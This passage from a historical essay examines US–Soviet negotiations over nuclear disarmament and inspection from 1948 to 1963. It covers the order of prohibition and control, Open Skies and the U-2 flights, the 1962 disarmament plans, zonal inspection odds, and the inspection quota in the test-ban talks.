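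Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the odds of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Soviet Union was offering to open up just enough for periodic visits, and in return it wanted the Americans to end their atomic secrecy. He thought the offer would have had a great effect if the Soviets had made it a year earlier.

The Soviet plan still put disarmament before inspection. The Soviet delegate insisted that the convention banning atomic weapons be in force before governments concluded the one creating the inspectors. The majority rejected the plan by nine votes to two on April 5, 1948. On May 17, after more than two hundred meetings, the Commission reported that it was deadlocked.

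Gromyko defended the Soviet order when the Security Council took up that report in June (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). He argued that governments had to decide what they were controlling before they set up controls, and that the only sensible purpose of controls was to enforce a ban. He also rejected the objection that some states might break a ban, since the same was true of every international agreement. This was a fair reply to anyone who wanted perfect certainty, but it did little to address the risk to a government that would have destroyed its bombs by the time it discovered a violation.

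In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that prohibition come first. Its deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, told the General Assembly that prohibition and control could take effect at the same time. On paper, this was a compromise between the Soviet and American positions.

The change might have meant little in practice. Under the Soviet text of August 1949, the two conventions would come into force together, but states would still have to destroy all their weapons within three months. An inspectorate would hardly have hired its staff by then. Hickerson said that the larger agency in the American plan could not take on its duties overnight, because it would have to recruit people and gain experience. Inspectors with narrower duties could have started sooner, but they would still have had to check every declared mine and plant in the Soviet Union within the same three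 months. The United States would probably have destroyed its weapons before the inspections were complete.

### Why the majority still refused

Much of the disagreement was about who would own the atomic plants. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make fuel for a bomb, and the French delegate Jean Chauvel argued in 1949 that a state could divert the material quickly and in secret. If states could legally run such plants, inspectors would have to watch what happened inside each one. Baruch proposed that only the Authority run dangerous plants. Any such plant under national control would then be "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would only have to find it.

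This made cheating easier to recognise, but it required far more of the host country than inspection did. An international body would run part of Soviet industry, and the treaty would set quotas for each country's atomic fuel and plants. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and described the proposed agency as a trust through which American business would control the world's atomic energy. An internal Soviet directive of November 1948 rejected quotas as useless without a ban, according to the Wilson Center.

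The majority softened the plan. General McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, explained in 1949 that the agency would no longer own ore in the ground, and that the treaty would set the quotas so that the agency could not change them at will. The agency would hold dangerous plants in trust for the countries concerned, and its inspectors would need warrants for some searches. McNaughton added that the majority had given up hope of creating an authority that could prevent and punish every violation, and now aimed for timely warning of violations. But the agency would still run the plants, and Yakov Malik, the new Soviet delegate, dismissed the changes as secondary.

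The two sides also disagreed about where inspectors could go. The Soviet plan allowed regular visits to mines and atomic plants, but it did not specify whose suspicion would be enough to start a special investigation. The majority wanted inspectors to search for hidden mines and plants anywhere in a country. When the majority asked about a permanent presence of inspectors, the Soviet delegate replied that continuous inspection "would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management". In 1948, experts from Canada, China, France and Britain, including Goldschmidt, concluded that the Soviet plan could neither prevent a state from diverting material nor reliably detect secret plants.

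The same experts objected that the plan had no prompt means of enforcement. Its inspectors would report to the Security Council, where the accused state might have a veto. The majority refused to allow a veto over either the agency's work or the punishment of violators. The veto may have mattered less than the delegates thought, because no UN vote could have forced a great power to give up a plant it had seized. Barnard and colleagues had not relied on such a vote. They expected protection to come from similar plants in other countries, which would let those countries arm too.

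The argument about order was still going on in August 1949, when six governments, including the American and the Soviet, began private talks on breaking the deadlock. Britain circulated a list of eight topics, with control first and prohibition fourth. Semyon Tsarapkin, for the Soviet Union, wanted to discuss prohibition first, arguing that without a ban there would be nothing to control. Britain's Alexander Cadogan replied that this was logical, but that countries with atomic weapons would need protection before they gave them up. The others agreed to discuss prohibition first. Chauvel noted that the order of discussion did not determine the order in which any measures would take effect.

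In October Malik accused Washington of wanting to control raw materials everywhere, including in the Belgian Congo, while keeping its own fuel plants outside the system indefinitely. He demanded that mines and plants come under control at the same time. Hickerson answered that the United States had never taken a position on the order of the stages. He said negotiators could write a schedule once governments had agreed on the type of control.

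This was a reasonable way to draft a treaty if both sides already wanted the same one. But a country behind in atomic weapons could not judge the risk of accepting international ownership until it knew when the United States would give up its bombs. Washington asked Moscow to accept the system before seeing the schedule, although American consultants had written in 1946 that the schedule might determine whether other countries could accept the system.

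### Whether the order of steps caused the failure

Stalin's bomb programme, which was under way before the Commission existed, is the main reason to doubt that any schedule would have worked. The first Soviet reactor began operating on 24 December 1946, six days before the vote on Baruch's plan. Decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones. The Wilson Center account takes this remark from a 2009 biography, so the remark is better evidence of Gromyko's later belief than of what Stalin had decided in 1946.

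The cables support the same conclusion. Molotov proposed the fifth point to answer American criticism, and nothing in Holloway's summary of them suggests that he and Stalin discussed what inspectors would see or how to protect Soviet secrets. Holloway concludes that the two men paid close attention to the Soviet position but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. They also wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them do that. Goldschmidt suspected that the Soviet leadership could safely offer inspection because the West was certain to refuse its demand that prohibition come first.

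The Soviet bomb programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused every deal. A country that is behind has reason to keep working on a weapon while it negotiates, in case the talks fail. The United States, which was ahead, also kept making bombs throughout the talks. Other governments did not act as though they expected a treaty either. In January 1947, a few weeks after voting for the American plan, Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb. It had lost access to American atomic work when Congress restricted cooperation in the summer of 1946.

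The American terms would also have been hard to accept for a more cooperative Soviet government, even one with no plans to cheat or to attack anyone. Most scientific experts thought that the Soviet Union would need three to six years to build a bomb. Baruch asked it to give up that chance early, along with the secrecy that protected it from attack, and to trust a Western majority to decide later that the United States could give up its bombs. A more cooperative government might have refused these terms and made a counteroffer that protected both sides. Gromyko's 1946 proposal, which set a three-month deadline and provided for no inspectors, did not protect both sides.

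The response to the later Soviet offer of simultaneous conventions suggests that order was not the main obstacle. The offer should at least have started a negotiation about dates if it had been, but the majority continued to reject the Soviet inspection system itself. Hickerson said that his government opposed those controls whether they took effect "simultaneously or otherwise", because they would deceive people into thinking that atomic energy was under control.

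In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly around which both sides had designed their schedules. The six governments kept meeting for weeks after the news broke without mentioning it. On October 6, Chauvel asked whether they should discuss it, and Cadogan agreed that the silence was rather absurd. Malik said that there was no longer any monopoly or secret and that he expected new American proposals. Hickerson offered none, but repeated an earlier question about whether the Soviet Union would negotiate only on the basis of national ownership, and said that he had still received no answer.

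Changing the order of steps would probably not have produced a treaty, because the two governments wanted different final systems and may not have wanted any system that left them without the bomb. Order would still have been a problem if they had agreed on ownership. They would have needed a schedule that did not require the Soviet Union to open up to an armed rival or the United States to disarm on trust, and neither government ever proposed one.

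Goldschmidt came to think that the majority had missed a more modest opportunity. The 1947 plan would have subjected every country's atomic plants to inspection, including the Soviet Union's, along with uranium mines, which later international inspections left out. Western governments might have accepted the inspection system and left the date for dismantling American bombs to a later compromise. In 1948, the experts had called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that no other nation could make them. By 1986, as Goldschmidt noted, 127 countries without such weapons had done so by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept theirs. He doubted that negotiators could have finished an agreement before the first Soviet test, but thought serious talks might have led to one that left only two countries with a small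 number of bombs each.

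## The Open Skies proposal of 1955

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States no longer had an atomic monopoly to give up. Its next proposal, made with Britain and France at the United Nations in November 1951, was that all states begin by disclosing their forces and weapons, including atomic ones, in stages, with verification along the way. The Soviet Union responded by again demanding a convention to ban atomic weapons. On January 12, 1952, it proposed, as it had in 1948, that the ban and "strict international control" take effect simultaneously. But the control body could not interfere in any state's domestic affairs, according to a White House chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. This condition might have left inspectors with little to do, because a government could call almost any search for a hidden weapon interference.

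### The Soviet plan of May 10, 1955

Three years later the Soviet Union moved much closer to the Western position. It accepted the West's proposed ceilings on armed forces: 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Premier Nikolai Bulganin reminded the other leaders that July that it had also agreed to abolish nuclear weapons in stages. The plan would station international officials at large ports, railway junctions, airfields and main roads, where they could see an army gathering for a surprise attack.

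Fixed posts would reveal less than inspectors who could travel freely, because the host would always know where the foreigners were. A June 1955 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, gave two Western objections to the plan: it did not clearly require the officials to be in position before disarmament began, and it did not give them full freedom of movement.

According to the ICAAD chronology, the Soviet government also admitted in the plan that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making nuclear weapons in secret. In 1946, inspectors would mainly have had to find mines and factories, which are large. By 1955 both powers had been making bomb fuel for years, and a state could hide some of it in an ordinary building. Inspectors could compare a state's declared stock with its production records, but such records are never exact. If a state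 had made enough fuel for 1,000 bombs, and inspectors could reconstruct its output only to within 3 per cent, it could keep back enough for 30 bombs without leaving a detectable gap in its accounts.

President Dwight Eisenhower acknowledged the same problem, telling the Geneva conference that the United States knew of no inspection method that could prove a state had eliminated its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still wanted a ban, and proposed the control posts as a safeguard against surprise attack. The United States instead decided that states should agree only to as much disarmament as inspectors could check, which for nuclear weapons was now very little.

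### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

On July 21, 1955, at a summit with the Soviet, British and French leaders, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each country would also let the other take unlimited aerial photographs of its whole territory and study them at home. The exchange could begin at once. A week later, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, explained that it would cover the location and layout of bases but not the design of nuclear weapons.

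Open Skies did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any weapons. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) said that the United States would reduce its armaments once an inspection system had proved reliable, and only "to the extent that the system will provide assured results". He did not say who would judge the system, how large the reductions would be or when they would start. Even Baruch had put inspection and American disarmament in the same treaty. Open Skies was the purest form of inspection first, because the Soviet Union would have opened its entire territory in return for access to American territory and an undefined promise of later cuts.

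Eisenhower's advisers thought the flights would be useful even if no cuts followed. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain to escape retaliation, and that aerial inspection could make a surprise attack impossible. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) also records Senator William Knowland's worry that hundreds of Soviet planes could drop nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" reconnaissance. Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few planes.

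### Was it espionage?

Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, objected to the proposal at the buffet after the session. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955) described his reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, but would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles during the war for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would be reassuring. His wartime example supported Khrushchev's objection, since Zhukov would have used the photographs to attack.

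Khrushchev was right that the offer limited no weapons. His espionage charge is harder to judge, because both sides would have been spying with permission. It depends on how much new information each side would have gained, and the private American records support him on this point.

The day before making the offer, Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that the United States would lose nothing from mutual overflights. The Russians already knew where most American installations were. An official American report in 1945 had included a map of Hanford, where the United States made plutonium, which Eisenhower called "a perfect bomber's map", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955). Dulles reported in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955) that the military advisers agreed "we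 would gain more information than would Soviets". He also wanted the offer to look spontaneous and hoped it would counter the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb".

The photographs would still have helped Moscow watch for a surprise attack, because they could show how many bombers were on an American runway that week, which an old map of Hanford could not. But in exchange the Soviet Union would have given up most of its military secrecy, at a time when, by later estimates, the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons. An accurate list of targets is especially useful against a small force, because the attacker has a better chance of destroying all of it.

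Khrushchev's son Sergei later described this fear from the Soviet side in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (Khrushchev, 2025). He writes that the Americans took the refusal as a sign that Moscow was hiding something dangerous, when its real secret was that it had nothing to hide. His father feared that the West might strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. This is a son's recollection, not a record of the leadership's discussions, but the motive closely resembles the one Coe and Vaynman found in British files from the 1930s.

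Eisenhower tried to combine the two inspection plans. At the buffet he told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet control posts if the Soviets accepted his flights, and he repeated the offer to Bulganin in writing that October. Washington also offered to open its overseas bases to aerial inspection. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to urge negotiators to give priority to both plans, but Bulganin refused the flights again in February 1956, according to ICAAD. The American concessions added inspection but no disarmament, so they did not address Khrushchev's complaint that armaments would stay as they were.

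It is unclear how much Eisenhower expected from the proposal. He later said he had known the Soviets would refuse, according to History's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*. The CIA (1992), in its history of the U-2 spy plane, concludes that he hoped for acceptance but had prepared for a refusal. The records from 1955 fit the CIA's version better. He pressed Khrushchev to accept the offer, and a week after the summit he told his advisers in a closed meeting to keep pushing it, even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals.

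### What the U-2 found

The U-2 was still in development during the Geneva summit. It could fly at 72,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters and missiles. Eisenhower had said he would give Open Skies "one shot" and fly the U-2 if the Soviets refused. The first flight over the Soviet Union took place on July 4, 1956, and four more followed by July 10.

The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost a hundred of its new Bison heavy bombers. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. Knowledge of Soviet weakness had slowed the American build-up, which was the opposite of what Khrushchev feared. But the pilots also photographed a bomber factory, a missile plant and a rocket-engine plant, all of which would have been targets in a war.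 Khrushchev could not have known in advance that Eisenhower would use the pictures to restrain his own air force, or that a later president would do the same.

Secrecy made the photographs less useful for calming fears at home. When the CIA lowered its estimates of Bison production that November, it could not say why, and some members of Congress suspected that the White House had reduced the figures to save money. If the photographs had come from an agreed inspection, officials could have shown them to Congress.

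The flights also give some idea of whether aerial photography could have warned of a surprise attack. Analysts did not complete their first assessment of the July film until the end of August, far too late for a warning. During the Suez crisis that autumn, a team in Europe developed and read the film soon after each plane landed, which helped American intelligence predict the Israeli, British and French attack on Egypt three days ahead. Open Skies could therefore have given useful warning, but only with frequent flights and quick analysis.

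Soviet radar detected the first U-2 flights, and Moscow protested on July 10. Eisenhower halted the flights over the Soviet bloc and told the CIA's director that if the Soviet Union did the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". By October he was saying the operations looked "provocative and unjustified" to the world, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum for the Record* (1956). He later let the flights resume. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on the twenty-fourth mission over Soviet territory, by Sergei Khrushchev's count. The incident led to the cancellation of a Paris summit that was due to discuss arms control or a test ban, according to the State Department's *U2 incident*.

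The U-2 gave the United States, the leading power, part of the inspection it had asked for, and gave the lagging Soviet Union nothing in return. The flights also weakened the Soviet bargaining position, because Moscow could not trade information that Washington already had. Still, two dozen flights in four years were a poor substitute for unlimited photography, and each one risked a crisis.

### Inspection zones

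In March 1956 the United States suggested testing aerial inspection on a strip of land 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country. The Soviet Union refused, according to ICAAD. But in November it said it would consider aerial photography to a depth of 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the NATO and Warsaw Pact forces, as NATO (1956) noted. That area would have covered both German states and much of France, but only the western fringe of the Soviet Union. At Geneva, Eden had suggested a joint inspection zone along the same line.

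On April 30, 1957, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, renewed the call for control posts and added a zone. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the zone contained about 2.78 million square miles of Soviet territory and 2.73 million of American territory. That was about a third of the Soviet Union and three-quarters of the United States. An American memorandum published by the State Department granted "a certain validity" to the Soviet point that the Soviet Union's territory was much larger and had long frontiers.

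The location of the zone mattered more than its size. The Soviet part lay in eastern Siberia and the Far East, while the American part covered Alaska and the western states, including Hanford and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The main Soviet nuclear plants and the missile test range at Tyura-Tam were much farther west, outside the zone. Zones let the two sides divide inspection into smaller concessions, as Schelling had recommended for other exchanges, but each side preferred to start where it had least to hide. The talks ended in September 1957 without an agreement.

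### The Open Skies Treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on March 24, 1992, and it entered into force on January 1, 2002. It allowed unarmed observation flights over the whole territory of each party. Like Eisenhower's proposal, the treaty did not require any party to disarm.

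The treaty limited what observers could learn, which made the old espionage objection easier to answer. Each party had to accept a yearly quota of flights and could fly no more than that number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus combined. The observing state had to give 72 hours' notice, and the host could put its own staff on board or insist on supplying the aircraft. The cameras could resolve objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Both states received the images, and any other party could buy copies, so a country with no satellites could study the same pictures as the United States.

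Under these rules, no party could keep the photographs to itself, but anyone could still use them to choose targets. The advance notice gave the host time to move or cover sensitive equipment, which also made the flights less useful for catching a cheater. Moscow could accept the flights probably mainly because American satellites had been photographing its bases for three decades, so the flights exposed little that was still secret.

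The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the imagery to help target infrastructure in America and Europe, much the same objection the Soviet Union had raised in 1955. Russia then asked the remaining parties to guarantee that they would not pass images of Russian territory to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Thirty-two states remain in the treaty.

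## General disarmament and the nuclear test ban, 1959 to 1963

On September 18, 1959, two years after the talks on inspection zones failed, Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that every state disband its armed forces within four years and keep only police with small arms. The Soviet declaration, which Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986) reprint in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, began with troop cuts and left nuclear weapons and missiles until the third and last stage. An international control organisation would gain powers as disarmament advanced, but it would have free access everywhere only after states had disarmed completely.

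Khrushchev's plan dealt with the fear of espionage by postponing most inspection until no military secrets were left to steal. The delay also meant that nobody could search a country for hidden weapons while its rivals were disarming.

### Control over disarmament, but not over armaments

Soviet diplomats described their position as control over disarmament without control over armaments. Suppose a state declares 100 missiles and agrees to destroy 30. Under the Soviet formula, inspectors could watch it destroy the 30, but they could not count those it kept. If the state had really started with 130, it would still have 100, and the inspectors would not know.

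Khrushchev explained his reasons on July 27, 1961, to John McCloy, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser. Kennedy had announced a military build-up over Berlin two days earlier, and Khrushchev asked whether they should discuss disarmament before or after the war. According to the Soviet record, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961), he then said monitoring without disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence". The English translation of his next remark is garbled, but he seems to have meant that the Americans might find fewer Soviet weapons than they expected and lose interest in disarming.

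He had grounds for this worry. By that September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. A full count of the weapons each state kept would have confirmed that estimate.

Khrushchev wanted inspection at each stage of disarmament to cover only that stage's measures. He would accept inspectors at railway junctions, ports and airfields, but would not let them near Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases abroad. Once disarmament was complete, inspectors could go anywhere, and no government would have a veto.

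### The sentence missing from the McCloy–Zorin statement

McCloy and Valerian Zorin, by then the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, spent the summer of 1961 negotiating principles for new disarmament talks. Zorin warned on September 14 that control going beyond the agreed measures "becomes the collection of intelligence", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961). McCloy conceded that inspection could cause problems for both countries but still insisted on it.

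Six days later they agreed on the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), under which states would disarm in stages with fixed time limits. No state was to gain a military advantage at any stage. Each new stage would begin only after a decision that states had carried out the previous one and that any further inspection arrangements were ready. Inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary" for verification. The two governments left open who would decide that a stage was complete.

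The Soviet Union had accepted the American draft except for one sentence, which required inspectors to check both that states made the agreed reductions and that the forces and weapons they kept did not exceed agreed levels. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, an American disarmament negotiator, advised Kennedy to drop the sentence. They thought that refusing an agreement over it would look like a pretext, and that McCloy could restate the American position in a letter. They also wanted to warn the press against thinking that disarmament was "just around the corner".

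McCloy sent Zorin the letter on September 20, the day of the joint statement. He wrote that whenever a treaty allowed states to keep a certain number of weapons, inspectors must have the power to make sure that they kept no more. Zorin replied the same day that the Soviet Union favoured control over disarmament but firmly opposed control over armaments, which he said would become legalised espionage.

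The American case was strong on detection. A state could understate its initial stock or build new weapons in a secret factory, and inspectors at the destruction site would still truthfully report that it had destroyed everything it had promised to. Zorin's objection was strong too, because inspectors looking for extra missiles would also find the permitted ones.

Both governments could cite the joint statement in support, because it tied the extent of inspection to "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage". If the measure was the destruction of 30 missiles, inspectors needed to see only those 30, but if it was a reduction from 100 missiles to 70, they also had to count the 70 that remained.

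### The two plans of 1962

The talks resumed in Geneva in March 1962, in the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on March 15. The United States submitted an outline on April 18, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published as *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962).

| | Soviet draft treaty | American outline |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1: length** | 15 months | 3 years |
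| **Weapons and forces** | Destroy all missiles, aircraft, ships and guns able to deliver nuclear weapons; close all foreign bases; cut American and Soviet forces to 1.7 million each | Destroy 30% of each main type of weapon; stop making bomb fuel; cut American and Soviet forces to 2.1 million each |
| **What inspectors could see** | Destruction sites, closed arms plants, budget records and peaceful rocket launches | Destruction depots, declared plants and the first inspection zones |
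| **Stage 2: length** | 15 months | 3 years |
| **Weapons and forces** | Destroy all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; cut forces to 1 million each | Destroy half of the remaining weapons, for a total cut of 65%; reduce nuclear stocks to an agreed minimum; cut forces to 1.05 million each |
| **What inspectors could see** | Destruction sites, and all uranium mines and nuclear plants | More zones, and a register of the remaining nuclear weapons |
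| **Stage 3: length** | 1 year | To be agreed |
| **Weapons and forces** | Disband all remaining forces except police | Disband all remaining forces except those needed for internal order |
| **What inspectors could see** | Any place at any time, once disarmament was complete | Every zone by the end of the stage |

Since 1959, the Soviet Union had moved missiles and bombers from the last stage of its disarmament programme to the first. According to *Letter, Foreign Minister Vaclav David to Prime Minister Viliam Siroky*, an internal Czechoslovak document, Moscow rearranged the programme in 1960 to come closer to Western views, especially French ones. Khrushchev told McCloy that it was practical to start with missiles because nuclear bombs were easy to hide, but there would be no point in keeping them without missiles, aircraft or submarines to deliver them. This order made verification easier,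 since a submarine yard is much harder to conceal than a bomb.

The first stage would still have been very dangerous for the United States. Within 15 months it would have given up its bombers, missiles, submarines and overseas bases and brought its troops home across the Atlantic. A Soviet army of up to 1.7 million would have remained within reach of Western Europe. Inspectors would have gained the right to search anywhere only at the end of the third stage, 27 months later. During those months, a state that had hidden a few missiles would have faced rivals that had none.

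The American outline put the greater risk on the Soviet Union. After three years, the United States would have kept 70 per cent of its weapons and all its bases, because states would not start closing bases until the second stage. Equal percentage cuts would also have preserved the American lead. If one state has 1,000 missiles and the other has 50, a 30 per cent cut leaves them with 700 and 35.

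Moscow also could not be sure that the second stage would ever begin. Under the April outline, any permanent member of the new organisation's Control Council could object and delay it for up to three months. The Security Council would then decide, which probably meant that the United States could use its veto. All militarily significant states also had to join before the second stage, which in practice included China, whose communist government the United States did not recognise. The Soviet draft let the disarmament organisation decide when to move on, and the organisation's council would settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Neither superpower could have blocked the next stage alone, although the Soviet Union kept its veto over enforcement.

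The outline contained some useful small steps. Each year, states would put a tenth of their original weapons in depots under international supervision before destroying them. For part of the year, a state could therefore have taken its weapons back if its rival did not meet its own obligations. The United States also adopted the old Soviet idea of observation posts at ports, railway centres and air bases.

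### Gromyko's offer to keep some missiles

Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, told the Geneva committee on March 15 that Moscow would accept any Western proposals on control if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament plan, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. The offer was of no use to a government that objected mainly to the plan's first stage.

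In July Moscow revised its plan and proposed cutting conventional weapons by 30 per cent in the first stage and by another 35 per cent of the original total in the second, the same percentages as in the American outline. It also extended the programme from four years to five.

The larger change came on September 21, when Gromyko told the General Assembly that both powers could keep a limited number of intercontinental missiles until the end of the second stage. Potyarkin and Kortunov record that both powers could also keep missiles for shooting down aircraft and other missiles. All these missiles had to stay on their owners' territory. In 1965 the Soviet Union extended the period to the end of the third stage and specified that the two powers could keep the warheads too.

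Gromyko's offer reduced the danger from hidden weapons, because neither power would have been left without missiles. It would also have ended the American lead early. If each side had kept 100 missiles, the Soviet Union would have reached equality within the first stage, now eighteen months long, without opening its whole territory. The draft left the number of missiles to later negotiation and did not state clearly whether inspectors could count the ones each side kept.

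### Wiesner's curve and Sohn's zones

Some American advisers looked for a compromise in which inspection would increase as arsenals shrank. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, drew a curve relating the amount of inspection needed to the number of weapons remaining. The curve started low, when both sides still had large arsenals, and rose steeply as the arsenals approached zero.

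Suppose cheating becomes dangerous when it increases a state's force by a tenth. If each side may keep 1,000 missiles, inspectors need to be able to find a hidden stock of 100. At a limit of 100 missiles they need to be able to find ten, and at a limit of ten, one.

The curve showed how much inspection was needed, but not how inspectors could examine part of a country without learning about the rest. Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, suggested dividing each country into zones and opening randomly chosen ones, one at a time. The American outline of 1962 included a version of this idea as a possible arrangement:

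1. Each state divides its territory into zones and declares how many weapons each zone contains, but not where they are.
2. Other states choose a zone, and only then does the host reveal the exact locations inside it.
3. Inspectors check the zone from the air and on the ground, while other arrangements prevent anyone from secretly moving weapons in or out.
4. The zone stays open, and inspectors move on to others until they have covered the whole country.

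A state would have to declare its weapons honestly in every zone, because it could not know which one its rivals would pick.

Suppose a country has 20 zones and opens them to inspectors in proportion to the American schedule of cuts. It would have opened six zones after the first stage, 13 after the second and all 20 after the third. If it hides its extra missiles in one zone, the chance that the first six include it is 6 in 20, or 30 per cent. If it spreads them over three zones, the chance that the first six include none of them is 14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18, or about 32 per cent, so inspectors have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one.

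| Zones opened | Stock hidden in one zone | Stock spread over three zones | Stock spread over five zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 68% | 87% |
| 13 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that inspectors find everything in an open zone and that nobody moves the stock. If inspectors had only an even chance of finding missiles in the right zone, the 30 per cent chance of detection would fall to 15 per cent. A careful cheat would keep everything in one place, so the first column is the most realistic. A 30 per cent chance of detection might still be acceptable after the first stage, when the United States would have 70 per cent of its own weapons left.

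Zonal inspection was less fair to the lagging power than it looked. If the state with 50 missiles, facing a rival with 1,000, spreads them evenly over its territory, it has 35 after the first stage, and inspectors know where about ten of them are, leaving 25 hidden. After the second stage it has about 18, with only six still hidden. The number of missiles that could probably survive a surprise attack has fallen by almost nine-tenths, while the rival's force has fallen by 65 per cent. A lagging power could reasonably ask for deep cuts on the other side before it opened many zones.

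The Soviet Union rejected zonal inspection as another form of control over armaments. Neither side's plan became a treaty.

### The test ban and the shrinking quota

A ban on nuclear tests was a much smaller undertaking, and the two sides began with inspection. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to plan how to monitor a ban. They recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, all with instruments to detect explosions. This network could identify most underground explosions of at least five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. But 20 to 100 earthquakes of similar strength would still look suspicious each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

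The American, British and Soviet governments began negotiating a test ban treaty on October 31, 1958, and immediately disagreed about what to settle first. The Soviet delegation wanted to start by agreeing to end tests, while the Western delegations wanted to start by discussing the control system. Within weeks all three countries had stopped testing anyway, without a treaty or inspectors, which was easy to do because any of them could resume. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret.

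New American data soon showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The United States therefore wanted more inspections, but the Soviet Union saw each inspection as a chance to spy. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested an annual quota of inspections. A quota would limit how much foreign inspectors could see, but a government planning a secret test would not know which tremors they would investigate. Khrushchev accepted the principle, and the argument moved to how many inspections to allow.

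| Date | Western request, inspections a year | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and proposed that each country rely on its own instruments. In 1962 Dean asked the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, whether Moscow would accept the Western draft treaty of April 1961 if the West removed the exemption for small underground tests and dropped some safeguards it had recently proposed. According to the US State Department telegram, Tsarapkin answered "categorically that he would not".

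Khrushchev renewed the offer that December, partly because he believed Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his own government to accept three and then found the Americans wanted more. Kennedy could not easily accept fewer, since two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty.

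Daley points out that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert; both were political judgements. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors in a year and that five were secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, they would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one test in seven visits and a 20 per cent chance in three. Real inspectors would do better by ruling out tremors that were too deep or in unlikely places. The difference between the two numbers was significant but hardly decisive. Agreeing on five inspections would not have ended the talks, because the two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

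In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. They took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could detect such tests with its own equipment, for example by collecting radioactive dust from the air, so the treaty required no inspections and neither side had to go first. But the treaty did not stop the development of nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

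### Testing the methods before the treaty

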